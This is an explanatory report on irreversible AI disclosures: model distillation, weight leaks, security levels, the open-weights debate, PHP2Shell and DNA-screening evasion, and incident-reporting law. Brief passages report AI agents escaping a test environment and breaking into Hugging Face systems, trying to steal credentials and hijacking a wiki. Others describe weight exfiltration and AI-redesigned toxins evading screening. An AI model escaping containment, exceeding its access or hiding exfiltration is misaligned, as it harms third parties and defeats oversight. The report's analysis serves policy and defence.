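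SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) observes that the agencies named models and methods in unusual detail, but offered no direct evidence for their view that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. Other figures come from the American companies, which have a commercial interest. According to Lawfare, Anthropic in February counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account could easily have looked like a busy customer's.

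Distillation is a partial leak because the copy is usually weaker than the original. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), a White House memorandum in April said that distillation campaigns don't reproduce the full abilities of American models but do let the copiers leave out the safeguards. Distillation is also gradual, so a developer that notices it can stop it partway, which is rarely possible when a file is stolen.

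Closing an account does not retrieve the answers it has already collected. In their advisory, the agencies suggested giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, which would spoil some of what they collect later. SecureWorld warns that a provider could easily mistake a legitimate heavy user for a distiller, and that user would never learn why the answers got worse. If a distiller publishes the weights of its own model, the abilities it copied become as hard to recall as those of any other published model.

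### Accident, theft and deliberate release

Weights can get out by accident, by theft or by the developer's choice, and the chances of repair differ.

| How the weights get out | What the developer can do beforehand | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental leak | Check what each release contains and who can open the storage | Remove the file immediately. This is a full recovery only if nobody has copied it |
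| Theft | Limit access and watch outgoing traffic | Help the police find the thief. Even if they seize a copy, they can't be sure it was the only one |
| Deliberate release | Test the model, filter its training data and release it in stages | Stop offering downloads and publish a safer replacement |

An accidental public leak may be the easiest to notice because people start discussing it, as they did with Claude Code. Theft can remain secret, and a foreign intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason not to share it. That would limit how many people could misuse the model, but the developer could not control how the thief used it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none had occurred, because a successful theft may leave little to document.

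A deliberate release gives the developer time to prepare. Z.AI let approved security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. It could still have stopped at either of the earlier stages. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers test the most dangerous version that others could make from the weights, not just the version they plan to publish. Few users have the skill and hardware to alter a large model, but one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

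### Keeping the weights from getting out

If a developer intends to keep a model closed, preventing a leak depends on security. In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises these levels.

| Level | Attacks it would probably stop |
|---|---|
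| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, using moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

Weights are large and can be kept in a few places, which helps the defender. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast them with the know-how behind a model, which employees carry in their heads and can give away in conversation. If a developer limits traffic out of its secure system to one megabyte per second, the 500-gigabyte model would take nearly six days to leave, and somebody might notice in that time, whereas the Claude Code file would take one minute. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*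 considers a thief who hides pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary answers. It proposes checking that the answers are genuine, which is meant to slow such a theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

SL5, the top level, requires much more than a speed limit. A first version of an SL5 standard, published in 2026, focuses on requirements that take years to meet, such as secure buildings, trustworthy hardware and specialised staff. Developers can't add these quickly once they need them, so the standard recommends that they start now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Some of the requirements resemble government security and may need government help.

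Most developers appear to be well short of that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. Developers may also fail to meet their commitments. The Claude Code leak shows that a company with a strong interest in secrecy can make the same kind of packaging error twice, although the leak did not involve weights and so does not show how well Anthropic protects them.

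### The dispute over open weights

Many companies think that publishing weights makes the world safer on balance. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) made this case in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3. The letter concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It also argues that outsiders can examine open models for flaws but can't detect some failures in closed ones, and that relying on a few closed models means one failure can affect everybody.

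The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, six weeks earlier, gives some support to that last argument. Anthropic's partners could have continued their defensive work if they had been running downloaded weights. Downloaded weights can't be recalled even when a model is dangerous, so legitimate users would also keep access after a mistaken or political recall.

The letter's supporters can also argue that a release does little harm when people can already get something similar. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus for judging openness by its "marginal" risk, which is how much risk publishing a model adds, given everything else that is available. Evidence of a large marginal risk has been scarce. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*, a US government review in 2024 concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, though it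 recommended building the capacity to monitor models and act later.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who founded the publishing software Drupal, uses this reasoning to argue that a government should block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition matters because a ban in one country achieves little if a similar model is available from another. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had made catastrophic harm much easier, but he believed one eventually would.

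Comparing each model with the last one is flawed because small additions accumulate. If each new release is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best model already available, no single release adds much, but ten of them add 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. Because nobody can withdraw the earlier models, each release permanently raises the baseline for judging the next. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Comparing new models with the tools people had before any of the releases would also help.

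Some of the damage from a leak also fades with time. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to 12 months. If a leading closed model leaked, open models would therefore match it in about a year, and it would lose most of its commercial value. Its danger might not decline in the same way, because the leaked copy keeps all its capabilities and becomes less dangerous only as people improve their defences, for instance by fixing the software flaws it can find. A leak could take away the year they would otherwise have had to do this before open models caught up.

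Amodei replied to the letter on Anthropic's website three days after it appeared. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. But he rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, particularly in biology, where an attack may be much quicker to prepare than a defence. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He acknowledged that this testing would have to be global and would therefore need China's cooperation.

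Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from free ones. Neither side wants a general ban, and both accept that weights cannot be recalled once public. They disagree mainly about what to do before there is clear evidence. The letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests first.

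The letter's approach makes sense for a hosted model, because its developer can withdraw it after the first demonstrated harm. Once weights are published, that harm may come to light too late to act on. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) similarly warn in *Beyond the Binary* that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. This supports Amodei's position on testing, but it doesn't settle how much danger a test would have to reveal to justify keeping a model closed. A strict enough testing regime could amount to the ban he says he doesn't want.

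### For which models does permanence matter most?

For most models, being unable to recall the weights is mainly a commercial problem. If the weights of a menu-translation model leak, the company loses an advantage over its competitors, and the public can use the model for free.

Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), roughly ranks more serious cases. It recommends security level 2 for models at its first thresholds for manipulation, cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction. For manipulation, the stated reason is that the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could build defences. It recommends level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. A thief could use either to build more powerful models, so one leak could lead to others.

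The framework's recommendation of level 2 security for models that could help with weapons is hard to reconcile with the permanence of a leak. The framework acknowledges that a leak "could be highly damaging" because some of these threats are difficult to defend against. Yet level 2, as RAND defines it, is not designed to stop a cybercrime syndicate. Stronger security slows research and costs money, so a developer can reasonably accept some risk of losing a model that gives only slight help. But if the help is substantial, level 2 looks too low when those drawbacks are weighed against a loss that nobody can reverse.

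Tse and colleagues recommend precautions based on how capable an open-weight model is compared with the best closed models. A model well below them needs only light checks, one on a par with them needs standard evaluations, and one that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit. This follows from the argument about added risk, but it can mislead when the best closed models are dangerous. A closed model may be acceptable only because of its filters, monitoring and account bans, which an equally capable open model lacks. They therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one. If a model turns out to be too dangerous after its release, they can only recommend measures for people other than its developer to take.

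## Can dangerous information be made harmless after release?

Even when people cannot take back dangerous information, they can sometimes make it useless by changing what it exploits. A stolen password, for example, stops working once its owner changes it. Fixing a flaw in popular software is harder because millions of people may have to update their copies. Some knowledge, such as a method for making a new pathogen, may have no such remedy.

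*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information is true, it can't be corrected the way a false police tip can. The paper distinguishes several kinds of hazard. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a fact that was already available but that few people had noticed. People can restrict access to a data file, at least before it spreads, but an idea may be harder to contain because it can be short enough to state in one sentence.

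### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on some of those servers.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that PHP's developers had known about part of the problem since 2024, when one of them noticed the first signs while making repairs after an outside audit. Nobody then knew a practical way to attack the flaw, and every proposed fix threatened to break something else. The security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. The foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

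In 2026, researchers working with AI showed that the danger was real. The security firm Calif was auditing PHP through an OpenAI program for open-source software, and on August 11 one of its researchers reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on August 24.

All of them kept quiet while the maintainers prepared a fix, a practice called coordinated disclosure. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a plan to get fixes to the biggest web hosts before the public release. The order matters because a published fix also shows attackers what was broken.

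The flaws stayed secret for 70 days. On October 20, two days before the planned release, their reference numbers began circulating online. Anyone who sees a reference number learns that there is a flaw to look for, even though the number doesn't describe an attack. This makes the number an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. The maintainers published the fixes on October 21, a day early.

Many site owners took their sites offline before the patches came out, according to Krazit (2026) in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*. Dowling (2026), in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*, cites a count of 32 UK government services that went down, mostly as a precaution. Banks and airlines in Japan also took services offline, Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

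Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and had seen millions by the next day. But officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any attempt succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit".

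Little had changed by October 26, when SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack. One security firm had linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the statement because it could not confirm the link. The chief executive of another firm, Trail of Bits, said its private exploit (a working method of attack) succeeded against ordinary servers.

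The calm may not have lasted. The November 4 headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) refers to a new exploit that "ravages servers". The repair was also incomplete. On November 19 the maintainers patched seven more critical flaws, and one of the patches corrected an October fix that had not fully worked (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another critical flaw had become public two days after the October release and was still unpatched on the morning of November 19, nearly four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

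By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle the question, because the flaws may have been too hard for most attackers to use, or the secrecy and the rush to patch may have worked. Whittaker credits both. Shutting down a government website for a day still seems reasonable given what its owners knew on October 21, because they could restore the service afterwards but could not take back data an attacker had copied.

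### The race between patching and attack

A patch makes the information useless only against machines that have installed it, so the damage depends on how many are still exposed when attackers have a working exploit. Suppose that a million servers have a flaw, that the owners of 100,000 never update them, and that half of the remaining unpatched servers get the fix each week. The exposed share after *t* weeks is

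0.1 + 0.9 × (½)ᵗ.

If an exploit appears on the day of the patch, attackers can reach all million servers. If it appears a week later, they can reach 550,000, and after three weeks, about 212,000. The number never falls below 100,000. These rates are invented, but they show why the maintainers warned the large hosts first. If those hosts had secretly patched 600,000 of the servers before the announcement, only 400,000 would have been exposed on the first day. Ordinary patching would take about 11 days to reduce the number that much.

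Patching is slow in practice for mundane reasons. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had arrived. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists four corrected versions and notes that PHP 8.1 and older will not get an official fix, so operators running those versions have to move to a newer one, which may break their websites.

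Patching also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first observed attempts to October 17, four days before the patches came out. Even an owner who updated on the first day had to check whether someone had already got in.

AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The dates support this, since the first reports came two months before the first known attempts. But Whittaker points out that the early attempts suggest some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. After the release, one security researcher's team built a working exploit in less than a day.

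Repair depends more on people. Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The foundation says that AI helps sort the reports, but that a person makes every decision and works on every patch. If AI finds flaws faster than a small group of maintainers can fix them, the number of known but unfixed flaws will grow, and somebody might leak any one of them.

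### WannaCry and the machines nobody updated

The best-known case of a lost race began when the US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered a flaw in Microsoft Windows and, instead of reporting it, built an exploit for spying. The agency then lost control of the exploit. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted the exploit online.

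The patch had been available for 59 days when attackers released WannaCry on May 12. The program used the exploit to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

In response, Microsoft issued a free patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier. But in June 2017 another destructive program, NotPetya, used the same exploit. It could also spread from an unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network. In August 2018, 17 months after the original patch, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at the chipmaker TSMC.

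So the NSA's secret lost most of its power, and a fully updated computer today is not vulnerable to that flaw. But the repair came too late for the hospitals, and it depended on Microsoft knowing what had leaked. If the agency had stayed silent, the exploit would have become public before anyone had started writing a patch.

### Why biology has no quick patch

A vaccine is biology's closest equivalent to a software patch, but it takes far longer to make and distribute. For this reason, Amodei, in his reply to the open-weights letter on Anthropic's website, feared that a biological attack could outpace the defence. He called defence "a multi-year operational task in the best case", and his example of the best case was Operation Warp Speed, the US program that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

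The history of those vaccines supports his point about defence. Scientists designed one of them within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. US regulators authorised the first in December, after trials, and at the end of 2021 about half of the world's people had not completed a first course. Most of that time went on testing, manufacturing and delivery, so designing a vaccine faster would not help much. The PHP maintainers, by contrast, needed 71 days to prepare their fix, but an owner could then install it in minutes.

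Governments can do some of this work, but they have to build the defences before they need them. The United States stockpiles enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, so knowledge about smallpox would be less useful to an attacker there than knowledge about a disease with no vaccine. Better ventilation and stores of protective masks help against many airborne diseases, including ones not yet identified.

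People who find Amodei's fear exaggerated mostly dispute how fast an attack could happen. Written instructions leave out much of what experienced scientists know from practice, which scholars call tacit knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s. Its attempts at biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone, though it did kill people with a chemical weapon.

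One group's failure can't prove that others would fail, especially now that AI can offer advice when an experiment goes wrong. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025, scored 44%. This shows that advice has become easier to get, but it doesn't show that a novice could follow it, because answering questions is easier than doing the laboratory work.

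Attackers also need materials, which a government can control more easily than knowledge. Controlling materials can make dangerous information useless to someone who has read it but can't get what it calls for, though such control doesn't shorten the years that a vaccine takes.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialised companies. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) calls this step a choke point, because a protein designed on a computer remains a design until somebody makes the DNA for it.

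Many suppliers therefore screen their orders. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that they compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and ask who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense. This protects only against orders placed with companies that screen. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance or legislation on screening.

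Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, tested whether AI could defeat the software behind these checks. They used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, on a computer. They ran the more than 70,000 altered versions through four screening tools, and thousands got past. The researchers then worked with the makers of the tools on a patch and distributed it before they published. Afterwards, the tools caught on average 97% of the versions most likely to work like the originals.

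The other 3% still got through. The researchers made none of these proteins, so nobody knows how many would be harmful. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that updated tools did well on a further test, but would fail if AI became able to design working proteins that bear little resemblance to known ones. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* similarly argues that screening may keep dangerous agents out of most hands for many years, while progress in protein design gradually makes it less effective. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the next challenge is predicting future harmful proteins.

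Microsoft Research describes the project as a "cybersecurity-style response", and the comparison with PHP is fair. The researchers found a flaw, kept quiet, helped to fix it and then published. They had an advantage over the PHP maintainers because a fairly small number of companies, rather than the owners of millions of servers, had to install the patch. Their patch works differently, however, because it makes an ingredient harder to buy but does not protect anyone from a pathogen that already exists.

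The team withheld its sensitive data from publication and gave it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva that decides who may see the data and on what terms. This arrangement, called managed access, lets other scientists check the work without giving the data to everyone. In Bostrom's terms, it contains the data hazard but leaves the idea hazard, since anyone who reads the paper learns that such redesign can work, and the design tools were already freely available.

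### What courts and journals could hold back

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a hazard leak, the release of information that helps people cause serious harm. *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren barred publication on March 26, reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

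The ban lasted less than six months. In May, a researcher working for the defence found a report on weapons design, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, covered much of the same ground as Morland. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article that autumn. The judge's order had bound the magazine, but Hansen and the newspaper were free to share the letter until a court ordered otherwise. The need for nuclear material, which few states can produce and governments guard closely, has done more than the ban to stop readers from building bombs.

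Scientific journals faced a similar choice in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had created forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In December a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 the researchers announced a pause in such experiments, and the pause lasted about a year.

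The board's plan needed a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who had good reason to see them, for instance to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but nobody could set one up quickly. In February, a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March, after seeing revised versions, the board reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

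Journals could have held back more than the court did, because they had the details before the public did. They lacked the managed access that Wittmann and colleagues later used. Managed access might have protected the methods, but the idea was already public because Fouchier had described his results at a conference.

Both disputes delayed publication by about half a year, but the delays did little to improve defences. Nobody could have built a defence against the hydrogen bomb in six months, and the H5N1 delay gave governments time to write rules for future research but not to vaccinate the public. By contrast, the 70 days of secrecy over PHP gave the maintainers time to finish a patch.

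### Is an answer to one user the same as publication?

A chatbot's hazardous answer reaches one person, while a scientific paper reaches all its readers. But someone who has worked to get past a model's safeguards may be more likely to misuse the information than most readers of a paper, who have ordinary reasons for reading it.

Multiplying the number of recipients by the share who would try to cause harm gives a rough comparison of the two. If 100,000 people read an article and one in 100,000 is dangerous, the expected number of dangerous readers is one. If one in 100 of the people who extract the same information from a chatbot is dangerous, the expected number per answer is 0.01, so 100 such answers would match the article. A developer who finds one bad answer should therefore search for others before concluding that the leak was small.

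The comparison leaves out how useful the answer is. Unlike an article, a chatbot can adapt its advice to the user's equipment and explain what went wrong, which partly makes up for the lack of tacit knowledge that would otherwise hold an attacker back.

A private answer has one advantage for repair, which is that the developer of a hosted model can use its logs, as with Fable 5, to find the user and warn the maintainers of any software flaw involved. Without that warning, a private answer can be worse than publication, because the attacker knows about a flaw that the maintainers don't. For a biological method, the logs may help the police find the user, but they can't stop the method from working. If the answer comes from a downloaded model, the developer has no logs.

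### From hours to never

The cases above suggest a rough order, from hazards that people can neutralise almost completely to those they can't neutralise at all. A hazard's place in this order can change. A disease becomes easier to neutralise when a government stockpiles a vaccine, and flaws in old software become harder to neutralise when the company stops supporting it while people still use it.

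| Hazard | What would neutralise it | How quickly | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a service that one company runs | The company repairs its own servers | Hours or days | Whatever attackers did before the repair |
| Flaw in software that others install | Each owner installs a patch | Weeks for most, years for the rest | Machines that nobody updates |
| Way around DNA screening | Screening companies update their tools | Months | Orders the tools miss and suppliers that don't screen |
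| Pathogen with a stockpiled vaccine | Health services vaccinate people | Weeks or months | Early infections and countries without a stockpile |
| Pathogen with no vaccine | Scientists develop one and factories produce it | A year or more, if it works | Deaths in the meantime |
| Design of a nuclear weapon | Nothing. Governments can only guard the materials | Never | The knowledge, for any state that gets the materials |

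## Who must repair a disclosure, and who pays when it cannot be repaired?

Governments are responsible for guarding nuclear materials, but when an AI model discloses something it shouldn't, its developer is usually the first who can respond. The developer won't always have a commercial reason to do so, but lawmakers can create one by requiring it to correct such errors or compensate the people they harm.

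### What the European Union can order

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

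The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (updated October 2025). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, as Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act* notes.

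The Act requires companies to file these reports "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. The Commission's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, does set deadlines. Signatories promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta declined.

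The EU AI Act is less clear about which errors a provider must report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI told the AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* questions whether the Act clearly required it to. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, and the break-in damaged none. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but don't bind companies or courts.

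The Act also applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, in which its agents flooded a software package registry and some tried to steal users' credentials.

An ordinary mistaken disclosure fits the definition even less well. If a chatbot shows one company's draft contract to another, the leak probably isn't a serious incident under the Act, however much it costs the company. A leak of personal data might be one, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Either way, the GDPR's separate rules on breaches would apply.

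A reporting duty also has no effect until somebody notices the error. In September, OpenAI filed a report about agents that had taken over a German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers had discovered the takeover, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had detected.

### Reporting in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require less. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and put the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that large developers must publish safety frameworks that include their plans for responding to incidents. Neither law requires them to prove they could withdraw a model.

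| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to the public | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
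| Specific power to order withdrawal | Yes | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force since January | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, with penalties ten times those in the final act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as bringing the act into line with California's law, while giving the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, points out that victims can't sue under the act.

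California's definition of a reportable incident covers leaks poorly. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a developer must report the theft of its model weights only if the theft causes death or bodily injury. A warning is of little use by then, because others need it early to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the stolen model could attack. The institute recommends making weight theft reportable as soon as it happens, and Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to propose a wider definition.

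These reports also go to officials, whereas breach-notification laws require companies to write to the people whose data was exposed. California publishes only an annual summary, and officials have no authority to share a report with other developers whose models may have the same fault.

### Which duties assume control of the model?

The AI Act uses "withdrawal" for stopping the further supply of an AI system and "recall" for getting a supplied system returned, switched off or disabled. For a hosted model the difference hardly matters, because the developer can do both by ending access. A developer that has published the weights can obey a withdrawal order by deleting the download page, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, and fining it would not bring them back.

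A developer that no longer controls a model still has a duty to report, though a weaker one. Without logs, the developer of a downloaded model would usually learn of an incident from the police or the press.

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a US bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to use it. Read literally, this requirement would forbid publishing the weights of any model it covered. Congress would have to decide whether it wants that result.

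### The bills before Congress

The kill-switch bill is one of several that were before Congress in early December 2026. None has become law, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless members pass or reintroduce them. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three they take most seriously, the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

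| Bill | Before release | After an error or harm |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval to release an advanced model | The government can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators test models inside the company, and the Commerce Secretary can refuse release | Emergency orders to halt a model, civil penalties, and liability to third parties for a model's unintended actions |
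| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations check developers, but there are no binding federal safety standards | The government can block a dangerous model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer must be able to shut its models down | The government can order it to do so |
| AI LEAD Act | No approval needed | Liability for defective design and failure to warn |

MONITOR relies most on approval before release, the AI LEAD Act relies most on liability after harm, and SAFE combines the two. Lawmakers worried about open weights have good reason to prefer approval, because an emergency order can't stop a model that people have already downloaded. SAFE would let officials test a model even before its developer used it internally, but Hashim and colleagues warn that most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start.

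Most of these bills include emergency powers, partly because the government now has to improvise. When it wanted Fable 5 off the market in June, it used export controls, which regulate foreign access. An earlier version of FRONTIER, from July, set out a procedure for orders to take a model off the market. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. Violations would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

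Other proposals would make developers pay more for harm without restricting releases. A model bill for US states by the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. It would also void contracts that make a developer's business customers pay for claims against the developer. A revised EU directive, which member states have until December 9, 2026 to apply, will give consumers similar protection for smaller harms. It makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable for injuries, damaged property and destroyed data. It doesn't cover a leaked secret as such, though the GDPR separately entitles people to compensation when unlawful handling of their personal data harms them.

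### When is liability enough?

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares these approaches. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Nobody has to tell the firm which precautions those are, which is an advantage when it understands its risks better than any official does, as AI developers probably do. Liability is also cheap to administer, because courts act only when somebody is harmed, whereas a regulator has to inspect everyone.

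But the firm will take too little care if it expects to escape a lawsuit or can't pay what it would owe. Regulation works better in those cases because an inspector can act before an accident, whether or not the firm could pay for the harm. Shavell concluded that combining regulation with liability would often work best.

Mistaken disclosures can fail both these conditions. Someone whose home address reaches a stalker may never learn which chatbot revealed it. An attacker who makes a pathogen may have used three models and a textbook, and each developer can blame the others. Courts also need to estimate the loss in money, which is easy for a fraudulent card payment but very hard for the exposure of a psychiatric record.

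The inability to pay matters most for the largest harms. Suppose that a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

But the firm can't lose more than it has, so the most it expects to pay is

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million.

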